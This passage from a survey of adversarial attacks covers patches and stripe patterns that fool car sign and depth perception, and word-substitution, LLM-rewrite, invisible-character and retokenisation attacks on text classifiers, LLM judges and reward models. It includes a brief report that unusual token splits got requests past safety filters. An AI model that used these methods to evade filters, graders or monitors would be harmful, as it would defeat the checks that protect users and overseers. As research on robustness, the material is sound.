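Over 20 independent moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it every time with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack with only a 10% chance of producing a false sign at each moment produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The number of moments is d/(v × s), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and s is the time it needs to store a detection. A car that covers the last 30 metres at 30 mph and stores a sign in about 0.11 seconds would have twenty moments. The experiments showed only that one second is enough to store a detection. If a car needs the full second, it has just over two moments in the same distance, and the 90% attack succeeds about 79% of the time.

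Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding methods, averaging over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The white-box tests used public detectors and printed patches outdoors.

| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | White-box success, average per frame | White-box success, allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
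| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Averaging an attack's success rate over distance hides the distances at which it is weak. RP2 hid the sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, where the car would have detected it. Expectation over transformation has the same drawback because it trains the attack to maximise an average. If the car stores past detections, an attacker trying to hide a sign needs to improve the attack at its worst distance, whereas making the car detect a nonexistent sign requires success at only one distance.

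The calculation assumes that the moments are independent, which is doubtful. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would still succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10% of the time. The real rates should fall between these figures and the calculated ones, so the calculation probably overstates how hard it is to hide a sign and how easy it is to create a false one.

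Memory also cannot explain all of the attacks' failures on the cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the only car that was fooled did have a memory. The low speed of the tests also made signs harder to hide. By the same formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many moments to detect a sign as one at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes a second, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds about 9% of the time over a 50-metre approach at 5 mph, but 67% at 30 mph. The parking-structure result may therefore understate how well the same patches would work on a street.

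### Patches that transfer between detectors

Wang and colleagues trained each patch on a single surrogate. Training on several at once may produce patches that transfer better, because a pattern that misleads two different detectors is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of either. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, the two types of detector that Wang's team had used separately. They then tested it on SSD, a third detector they had not used in training.

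The scores below are mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds the right objects and falls when it draws false boxes. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. The pictures come from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and the program placed the patch digitally in the centre of each object.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
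| Earlier method, trained on YOLOv5 only | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| Trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| Trained on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 | 21.00 |

The white patch is a necessary control, because anything that covers the middle of an object makes it harder to detect. Compared with that control, the patch trained on two other detectors lowered SSD's score by 20 points. The earlier patch, trained on YOLOv5 alone, lowered it by about 15. A patch trained on SSD and YOLOv5 lowered it by 31. Much but not all of the effect therefore transfers to a detector the patch wasn't trained on.

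Zhu and colleagues also adjusted the weight of each detector during training, but leaving this out raised the scores by less than half a point. Leaving out the total variation term raised Faster R-CNN's score much more, from 29.27 to 37.81. The team printed its patches and filmed them on vehicles and people, but gives only example pictures of these tests and no success rates. All its target detectors are public models, so it is unknown whether joint training would have fooled more of Wang's cars.

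### Stripes and stereo depth

When an attack transfers between models, it usually suggests that they have learned similar mistakes. In stereo vision, a patch can also transfer because the measurement is ambiguous before any learned model interprets it.

A stereo system measures distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between their pictures than a distant one. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of F pixels, an object at distance Z shifts by F × B/Z pixels. The system finds the same point in both pictures, measures the shift and solves for Z. With cameras 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

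If the object is covered with identical vertical stripes that repeat every 6 centimetres, the pattern repeats every 6 pixels at 10 metres. A stripe in the left picture then matches the right picture equally well at shifts of 6, 12 and 18 pixels, which correspond to distances of 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. As the car approaches, the shift and the stripes grow at the same rate, so the false distances stay at twice and two thirds of the true one. Nothing inside the pattern identifies the right match, so a system has to rely on something else, such as the edges of the pattern or the surrounding scene.

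The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. The study is for the November 2026 meeting of ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. The researchers found the same vulnerability in several sensors, in traditional algorithms and in AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and a striped fence can cause the same error without any attacker. The announcement does not report how often the error occurs.

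Work on individual patches supports the idea of a common cause. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches over types of pattern instead of adjusting single pixels, and its patches also misled traditional stereo methods that involve no learning. Retraining learned models on the patterns found gave them only limited protection against new ones. Rampazzi's group tries to remove the cause instead. For traditional algorithms, it wrote software that recognises a repeated pattern and keeps the system from choosing the wrong match. It also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

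However, ambiguity alone doesn't guarantee an error. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that textures that misled stereo models in digital tests worked poorly as physical patches when simply repeated. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, which gave the patch a striped structure, made it much more effective. The details of the pattern therefore matter, even though the underlying weakness does not come from training.

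Comparing a neural network with a method that involves no learning is a practical way to locate a fault. If the network and a traditional stereo algorithm misjudge the same stripes, more training data for the network probably won't fully fix the problem. By contrast, when a network misreads a stop sign that people can easily read in the camera image, the error arises in the learned model.

### A weak component or a danger on the road?

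Researchers disagree about how much laboratory tests of patches show about real traffic. Those who see patches mainly as a weakness of one component can point to the 28 failed combinations, and to the fact that a successful attack in those tests only kept a symbol off the dashboard while the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to directly affect commercial sign recognition in general. They tested only sign recognisers, so the conclusion may not hold for newer driving models that take both images and text.

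One of the four cars was more vulnerable than the average across all of them. Two of the six patches aimed at its stop-sign function worked in every run, including one from RP2, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in the original tests. An attacker can rent the same kind of car, try several patches and keep the one that works. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older model, but they could not inspect the system to check.

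False signs and false obstacles are a more serious concern than hidden signs. When Wang and colleagues applied their memory formula to Zhao's methods on six public models, the hiding attack transferred with 12.4% success and the appearing attack with 64.2%. These tests used models rather than cars, and the assumption of independence favours the appearing attack. But commercial systems have treated brief false images as real. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* describes experiments in which researchers projected images onto the road or inserted them into a billboard commercial for a fraction of a second. *DoubleStar* produced false obstacles in two commercial stereo cameras by shining light at them from two sources.

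The danger is also greater when the false measurement feeds directly into the car's decisions. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered whole objects with a printed texture that made their measured depth blend into the background. This caused a complete set of driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. In the Florida test, the false distance was also enough to trigger braking, which can cause a rear-end collision even if the car's other systems work as designed.

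The evidence supports treating attacks that hide real signs differently from attacks that create false ones. A hiding patch copied from a paper and stuck on a random stop sign would probably fail on most passing cars. An attacker who knows the target's model, or who needs only one false detection, is much more likely to succeed. If a car remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hiding attacks only has to restore detection once as the car approaches, but a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach.

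## Word substitution: changing a text without changing its meaning

Pixel attacks depend on small steps, which text does not allow. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a word vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But moving from one word's vector to that of the nearest real word usually takes a step so large that the gradient is no longer reliable.

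Anyone who compares an altered text with the original can also see that a word has changed, whereas they may miss a difference of one brightness level in every pixel of a photograph. Testers therefore require the altered text to keep the original meaning, so that the correct answer stays the same. The perturbation budget becomes the number or share of words the attacker may replace.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list three further conditions a tester may impose. The change should add no grammatical errors, alter only a limited part of the text, and give readers no reason to suspect tampering. The conditions that matter depend on the attacker. For example, a student disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar.

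Changing a word without changing the text's meaning usually preserves the correct answer, but not always. If a classifier distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Counting the possible texts

Suppose a review has 20 words and each word has five synonyms. Each position can then hold any of six words, including the original, so the review has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible versions. A computer that tested a thousand versions per second would need about 116,000 years to try them all.

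Limiting the attacker to four changed words reduces the number to about 3.2 million, which the same computer could test in under an hour. In a 200-word review, the same 20% limit allows 40 changes, which again makes an exhaustive search impossible. Attackers therefore need a way to choose which words to replace and in what order.

### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later studies often use for comparison. It is a black-box attack that needs only the probability the model gives to each label. It works as follows:

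1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. It skips very common words such as "the" and "when".
2. Find candidates. For the most important word, the program looks up the 50 closest words in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Jin and colleagues give a minimum of 0.7, although Morris and colleagues list 0.5 for the same attack.
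3. Filter the candidates. The program discards words with a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining word into the sentence and compares the old and new sentences with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates that change this vector too much drop out.
4. Replace the word. If any candidate changes the label, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most and goes on to the next word.

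This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each word and never revisits that choice. For the 20-word review it needs at most 121 queries: one for the original, 20 for the deletions and 100 for the synonyms.

One sentence that Jin and colleagues attacked comes from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler made a classifier label it positive by replacing three words. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the steps.

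Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. Removing "contrived" lowers it to 0.55, removing "totally" to 0.70 and removing "situations" to 0.80, so the program starts with "contrived". The best replacement, "engineered", lowers the probability to 0.75, which isn't enough to change the label. Replacing "totally" with "fully" then lowers it to 0.58, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.46. The label is now "positive", with a probability of 0.54, so the search ends. The new sentence is still a complaint, although "engineered" is milder than "contrived".

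TextFooler's main target in 2019 was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before and that developers adapted to many classification tasks. When TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in long film reviews from the website IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. On short film reviews it fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Replacing the same share of randomly chosen words left it at 68.3%, so most of the effect came from choosing the right words. The examples transferred only moderately to other models, which still classified between 75% and 90% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly.

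### Replacements from context and population-based search

TextFooler looks up synonyms without regard to the surrounding sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, instead use BERT to generate replacements. BERT learned language by filling in blanks, so its suggestions tend to fit the context, but they may not be synonyms. If the attacker blanks out the last word of "I like the cat", "dog" fits as well as "cat". Li and colleagues therefore leave the original word visible when BERT predicts replacements. BERT also does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews they remove antonyms with a dictionary.

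*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and favours those that bring the model closest to an error. It combines the word replacements from two such texts into a new text, then adds another random replacement. The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a public library of text attacks, has a population of 60 and runs for up to 20 rounds. It considers at most eight candidate replacements for each word and changes no more than 20% of the words.

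Li and colleagues compared the three attacks on BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews (95.6% before attack) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| AG news reports (94.2% before attack) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
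| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

TextFooler's large apparent advantage over the genetic search here came from its more lenient filters for which replacements to accept. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's filters, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. The greedy search is still more practical, because the genetic search needed about 40 times as many queries.

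### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Many of the published examples change the meaning of the original text. In one of TextFooler's successful attacks, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier is arguably right to change its label from positive to negative on this text.

Morris and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and hired ten people online to rate each one. The raters saw the two versions side by side and rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of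 TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people on average agreed that the substitutions preserved the meaning. This required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, along with a grammar check. On five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word similarity filter had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp reviews from 5.3% to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%.

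The lower rates are also imprecise. Strict thresholds discard some good synonyms, which makes the model look more robust than it is. But the grammar check misses errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form, and the checker found about one error. They noticed that the tightened attack often succeeds through such changes, because "recommend" and "recommends" have very similar vectors.

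Some valid failures remain even under strict filters. A BERT classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films", a change that would not alter any reader's verdict.

Later studies also found many invalid examples, but their figures differ widely because they measure different things. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews, including the output of nine attacks, four of which are in the table. The fast genetic attack is an improved version of the attack by Alzantot's group, and CLARE takes its replacements from a language model.

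| Texts | Readers chose the correct label | Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Fast genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Across all nine attacks, readers mislabelled 28% of the altered texts, compared with 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks added only about 17 percentage points to the error rate. With CLARE, readers did little better than chance. With TextFooler, they thought much of the meaning had gone but still chose the correct label almost as often as for unaltered texts, since a review can lose its exact sense and remain recognisably negative.

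In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of single replacements with a probability calculation and concluded that far more attacks fail to preserve meaning, between 96% and 99% of those they analysed. Requiring every replacement to be acceptable is a very strict standard for texts with several changes. If half of all replacements were acceptable, independently of one another, only 3% of texts with five replacements would pass.

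Chiang and Lee examined the replacements made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, while 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word. For example, "I highly recommend it" might become "I highly urge it". BERT's suggestions were worse by this measure, with an average of 0.14 synonyms with the right sense in a list of 30. The measure is strict, since a word can fit even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. But the sentence encoders meant to filter out bad replacements gave sentences with antonyms about the same similarity scores as sentences with synonyms.

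Jin and colleagues had also asked people to label 100 film-review sentences, and the labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases. That fits the later finding that TextFooler rarely changes the label a reader would choose. Their judges' similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 is harder to reconcile with Morris's ratings. The question Jin's judges answered may explain part of the difference. They said whether two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues warn that people call sentences similar when they share most of their words. Jin's study also used only two judges.

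A spammer may not need to preserve a message's exact meaning, as long as it still sells the product. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to state which system they are attacking and choose criteria that suit it. For claims about whether a model understands language, however, invalid examples must be excluded. The evidence suggests that BERT was vulnerable to synonym substitution, but much less than its 2019 results implied.

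Invalid examples can also spoil a defence that trains on them. Jin and colleagues reported that training BERT on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated such training five times with TextFooler's examples and five times with the smaller set from the tightened attack, and found no significant gain in robustness. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the smaller set slightly raised it.

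### Words with little room for change

Negations and near-negations such as "hardly" are especially risky to replace. One example that Morris and colleagues collected changes "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence, and a reader might well do the same. The two words fit the same place in a sentence, but "hardly" reverses the claim that follows.

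Sentiment words cause a subtler problem because synonyms often differ in how much approval they express, and one may be a compliment while another is an insult. For example, TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" in praise of a documentary's story. In a sentiment test, the replaced word often determines the correct answer, because the attack targets the most influential words.

Specialist texts allow even fewer substitutions. In ordinary conversation "theft" and "robbery" are nearly interchangeable, but in law a robbery involves force or the threat of it. Patients may say "acute" when they mean "severe", but doctors use it to describe an illness that comes on suddenly. General word vectors place such pairs close together because people use them in similar contexts, so anyone testing a legal or medical system needs a specialist to approve the list of replacements.

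Whether a replacement is valid can also depend on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence therefore changes the correct answer from "follows" to "undecided", though the same replacement would not affect whether a film review is positive or negative.

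### Language models that write the changes

TextFooler and BERT-Attack need a probability or score for the correct label, which many current language-model services don't provide. Newer attacks need only the label and use a language model to rewrite the whole text, so they can change sentence structure as well as words. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested this approach on models that detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In the more elaborate of their two methods, one model explains the target's decision, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks whether the new version is still similar to the original. The process runs for up to eight rounds of feedback.

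This method succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o, depending on the task, and on 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B. An older attack that prompts a model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases with fixed instructions never exceeded 1.2%. Both targets date from 2024 and have since been replaced by stronger models, but attackers can use the stronger models too.

The rewritten texts are fluent, which removes one of the main faults of the earlier attacks. A filter that looks for improbable wording missed at least 95% of the examples made with GPT-4o. But the attacks still don't always preserve meaning. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that hateful messages had often become less aggressive, spam had lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake news contained newly invented scenarios. The similarity checker had approved these texts anyway. A hate-speech filter is right to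 pass a message that is no longer hateful, so the success rates probably overstate the weakness of such filters, as they did for TextFooler. Measuring the overstatement would require independent human ratings of the rewritten texts.

### When the output is free text

Free-text answers have no label to check, so testers need another way to score them to find out whether a reworded question causes a failure.

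If the tester has a reference answer written in advance, they check whether the model's output agrees with it. This works well for a date or a sum, but a strict comparison rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and a loose one may accept "not in 1912" because it contains "1912". Without a reference answer, the tester can compare the model's output for the changed text with its output for the original.

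Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, took the second approach with small language models. They measured the difference between two outputs by edit distance, which is the amount of editing needed to turn one into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. When they replaced 5% of the words in GPT-2's input with synonyms, the outputs differed by 0.13. When they replaced 30%, the outputs differed by 0.42 with synonyms and 0.57 with random words. They picked which words to replace at random, so these figures describe ordinary sensitivity, not the worst case. A large edit distance also doesn't show that the output got worse, because two good continuations of a story may have few words in common.

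A more flexible method is to have another language model judge the answer. It can recognise a correct paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes. When comparing two answers, judges may favour whichever comes first, so testers often show them each pair in both orders and average the results. Attackers can also manipulate a judge through the text it grades. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, Maloyan (2026) found that a committee of different models is harder to manipulate than a single weak one.

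An adversarial search finds the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's, so even a small error rate in the judge is serious. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of good answers as failures and an attacker tries 50 rewordings of one question. If the judge's errors are independent, the attacker has a 92% chance of finding at least one apparent failure, even if the model answered correctly every time. To limit this problem, testers can have people check the apparent failures, and can run the unaltered question equally often to see how many failures the judge reports without an attack.

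The same difficulty arises when attackers reword requests that a model learned to refuse in safety training, because someone must decide which answers count as harmful.

### Models that score texts

Some language models return a number instead of text, which makes their failures easier to define. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts the best candidates in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers during training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that these models are a better subject for adversarial tests than models that generate free text. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first, or if an answer that people rejected scores higher than the one they chose, so no judge has to interpret the output.

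One of their attacks uses a language model to propose replacement words that fit the context. At each step, the search tries 256 altered texts and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The table shows the results before and after adversarial training that combines several kinds of attack. In the average number of steps, each failed attack counts as 512.

| Model | Success before training | Average steps | Success after training | Average steps |
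|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% | 34 | 100% | 44 |
| Reranker | 93.8% | 88 | 92.4% | 116 |
| Reward model | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |

Training increased the amount of search the attacks needed but hardly ever prevented them. The same models would have looked robust if the attacks had been allowed less search. The protection was also specific to the type of attack. Training a reranker on simple character and word edits did not help against inserted sentences, which raised a relevant passage's score in 23.0% of cases, compared with 21.1% before that training. Training on inserted sentences cut that figure to 0.2%.

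These attacks don't have to preserve a text's meaning, but they rely on a bad text staying bad, which becomes less certain with every replacement. If people rejected an answer because of one wrong date and the search happens to insert the right one, the answer has improved and the reward model is correct to raise its score. Similarly, dozens of replacements may make an irrelevant passage relevant. With automatic scoring, testers don't have to judge free text to get a result, but they still have to read a sample of the winning texts to confirm that they are still bad.

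## Character noise and look-alike letters: text people can still read

Replacing a word can change what a sentence means, but a reader who sees "beuatiful" in a film review still knows which word the writer intended. Attacks that alter single letters therefore avoid most of the disputes over whether a synonym changes the meaning. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, checked this on 50 reviews whose altered letters had misled a classifier. In their human study, 48 of these reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

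### Edit distance and what the reader sees

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) proposed edit distance as the counterpart of a norm for text. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character operations, usually insertions, deletions and replacements, that turns one text into another. "Heart" and "herat" are two replacements apart, or one operation apart if the tester also allows swaps of neighbouring letters. The perturbation budget is then a maximum number of edits.

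A small norm usually means that a change to an image is hard to see. Edit distance has no such connection with what a reader notices:

- **Typos.** The reader sees the error and corrects it. The edit distance may be only 1.
- **Look-alike and invisible characters.** The reader sees nothing unusual. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and it includes characters with no width at all. The edit distance can run into the hundreds.
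- **Retokenisation.** The text is identical and the edit distance is zero, but the model receives it divided into different pieces.

### How one letter changes the model's input

Most language models receive text as a sequence of numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. One common method builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare strings stay split into several.

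Suppose that "beautiful" is a single token. "Beuatiful" is too rare to have its own token, so the tokeniser might split it into "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". Swapping two letters then replaces the token through which the model learned the word with four unrelated ones. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a Turkish example. After a spacing error in "gün sayısı" ("day count"), one tokeniser produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", the last two of which are Turkish words for "month" and "heat".

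Deleting a whole word changes fewer tokens than replacing one of its letters. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

### Choosing which letter to change

An attacker could try every letter at every position, but a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols allow 13,800 single replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate the effect of all of them at once. Their white-box attack represents each character as a list with one entry per symbol, which is 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the rest. Replacing a with b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so

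estimated rise in loss = (gradient for b) − (gradient for a).

If the gradient of the loss at the last letter of "mood" were 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P", replacing "d" with "P" would raise the loss by an estimated 1.3. The estimate is rough because the step from 0 to 1 is so large. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising texts at each stage and tries further edits on each.

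When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters in news reports, HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence. In one report, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from world news to science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only edits that did not create an existing word, and readers' median accuracy fell by less than two points. Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%.

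DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the classifier's scores. It first ranks the words by importance. One ranking method replaces each word with an "unknown" token and measures how far the score falls, much as TextFooler does by deleting words. Another method, suited to networks that process words in order, measures how the score changes when a word is added to the text before it. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it subtracts the score for "This is definitely my" from the score for "This is definitely my favorite". The attacker can also add the difference between the scores for "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant". DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-ranked words, such as by changing "artist" to "artsit" or "artst". Across eight datasets, it reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level network and 48% for a character-level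 one.

### One chosen typo per review

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for edits that cause errors, by trying every permitted one. They edited only words of four or more letters and left the first and last letters unchanged, since people can read jumbled words as long as those stay in place. A single edit per review roughly halved BERT's accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
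|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Most accurate word recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser that replaces unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The word recogniser is a small network that corrects the text before the classifier receives it. For each word, it takes the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. Swapping two inner letters leaves this input unchanged, so an attacker limited to swaps achieved nothing. The recogniser in the last row made more mistakes than the one above it (10.6 wrong words per hundred, against 6.9) but protected BERT slightly better. It turns every unfamiliar word into "a", which leaves the attacker with fewer outcomes to try.

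Models with finer tokens also did worse because edits to a word can give them more distinct inputs. An attacker can insert a letter inside "beautiful" in about 200 ways. A word-level model receives nearly all of these as the same "unknown" token, whereas a character-level model receives about 200 different inputs, any of which might cause an error. A single edit chosen by the attacker lowered the word-level model's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and the character-level model's from 70.3% to 32.6%.

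The defence is narrow because Pruthi's group trained the recogniser on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used, which did not include look-alike letters.

### Characters that nobody sees

Boucher and colleagues attacked language models with changes that leave the displayed text the same. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which reuses their method, lists look-alike letters, invisible characters, and control characters that reverse text direction or delete a neighbouring character on screen. Many of these characters are missing from a model's vocabulary, so the tokeniser produces an "unknown" token or the wrong pieces. The attack is black-box. Like the genetic attack on words, it evolves a population of altered texts within a limit on the number of changes.

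Criminals had already used the idea against ordinary filters. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which identified 24 usable zero-width characters, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put such characters inside malicious links to evade Microsoft's checks in Office 365. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that look-alike and invisible characters in text messages arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS.

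A program can detect these changes far more easily than a person can. But deleting all invisible characters would damage some legitimate text. Persian spelling, for example, requires U+200C, an invisible character that keeps neighbouring letters from joining.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) put invisible characters after every character of school mathematics problems, as a way to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. They applied one fixed scheme to every model and did not search for the most harmful placement. One invisible character after each visible one reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 95.6% to 57.5%, and three reduced it to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three.

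A cheat who knows about the invisible characters can undo much of their effect by changing the prompt. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems when they contained one invisible character per letter. It solved 66.0% when the prompt told it to remove the noise, and 78.8% when the prompt also included a worked example.

### The same text in different tokens

Retokenisation divides the same text into different tokens, which tests the effect of token boundaries without altering the text. For example, a tokeniser might always encode "probable" as one token, although its vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able". Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split prompts at random in such alternative ways and compared the model's internal states with those for the usual split. The difference shrank during training in every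 layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. The model had learned much of the equivalence between splits without being trained specifically to do so, but the choice of split could still affect its answers.

Attackers can exploit the remaining difference. Altıntaş and colleagues cite work by Geh's group in which splitting a request into unusual tokens got it past safety filters. The attacker has to supply the tokens directly, which someone typing into a chat window cannot do because the provider's tokeniser divides the text.

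### Random noise and the choice of tokeniser

Tao and colleagues tested how random noise, with no attacker, affects nine sentence encoders. They scored each encoder on how well its vectors reflect similarity of meaning. All nine kept between 87% and 89% of their original score when 10% of words were deleted, but between 51% and 63% when 10% of characters were replaced.

The two rates are not equally severe, because replacing one character in ten damages about 41% of five-letter words. That could explain the lower scores, but not why the models differed so much more from one another. The tokeniser explains much of the wider spread between models, since the spread shrank by more than half among those that shared the MiniLM tokeniser. Eighteen text-generating models showed the same pattern more weakly.

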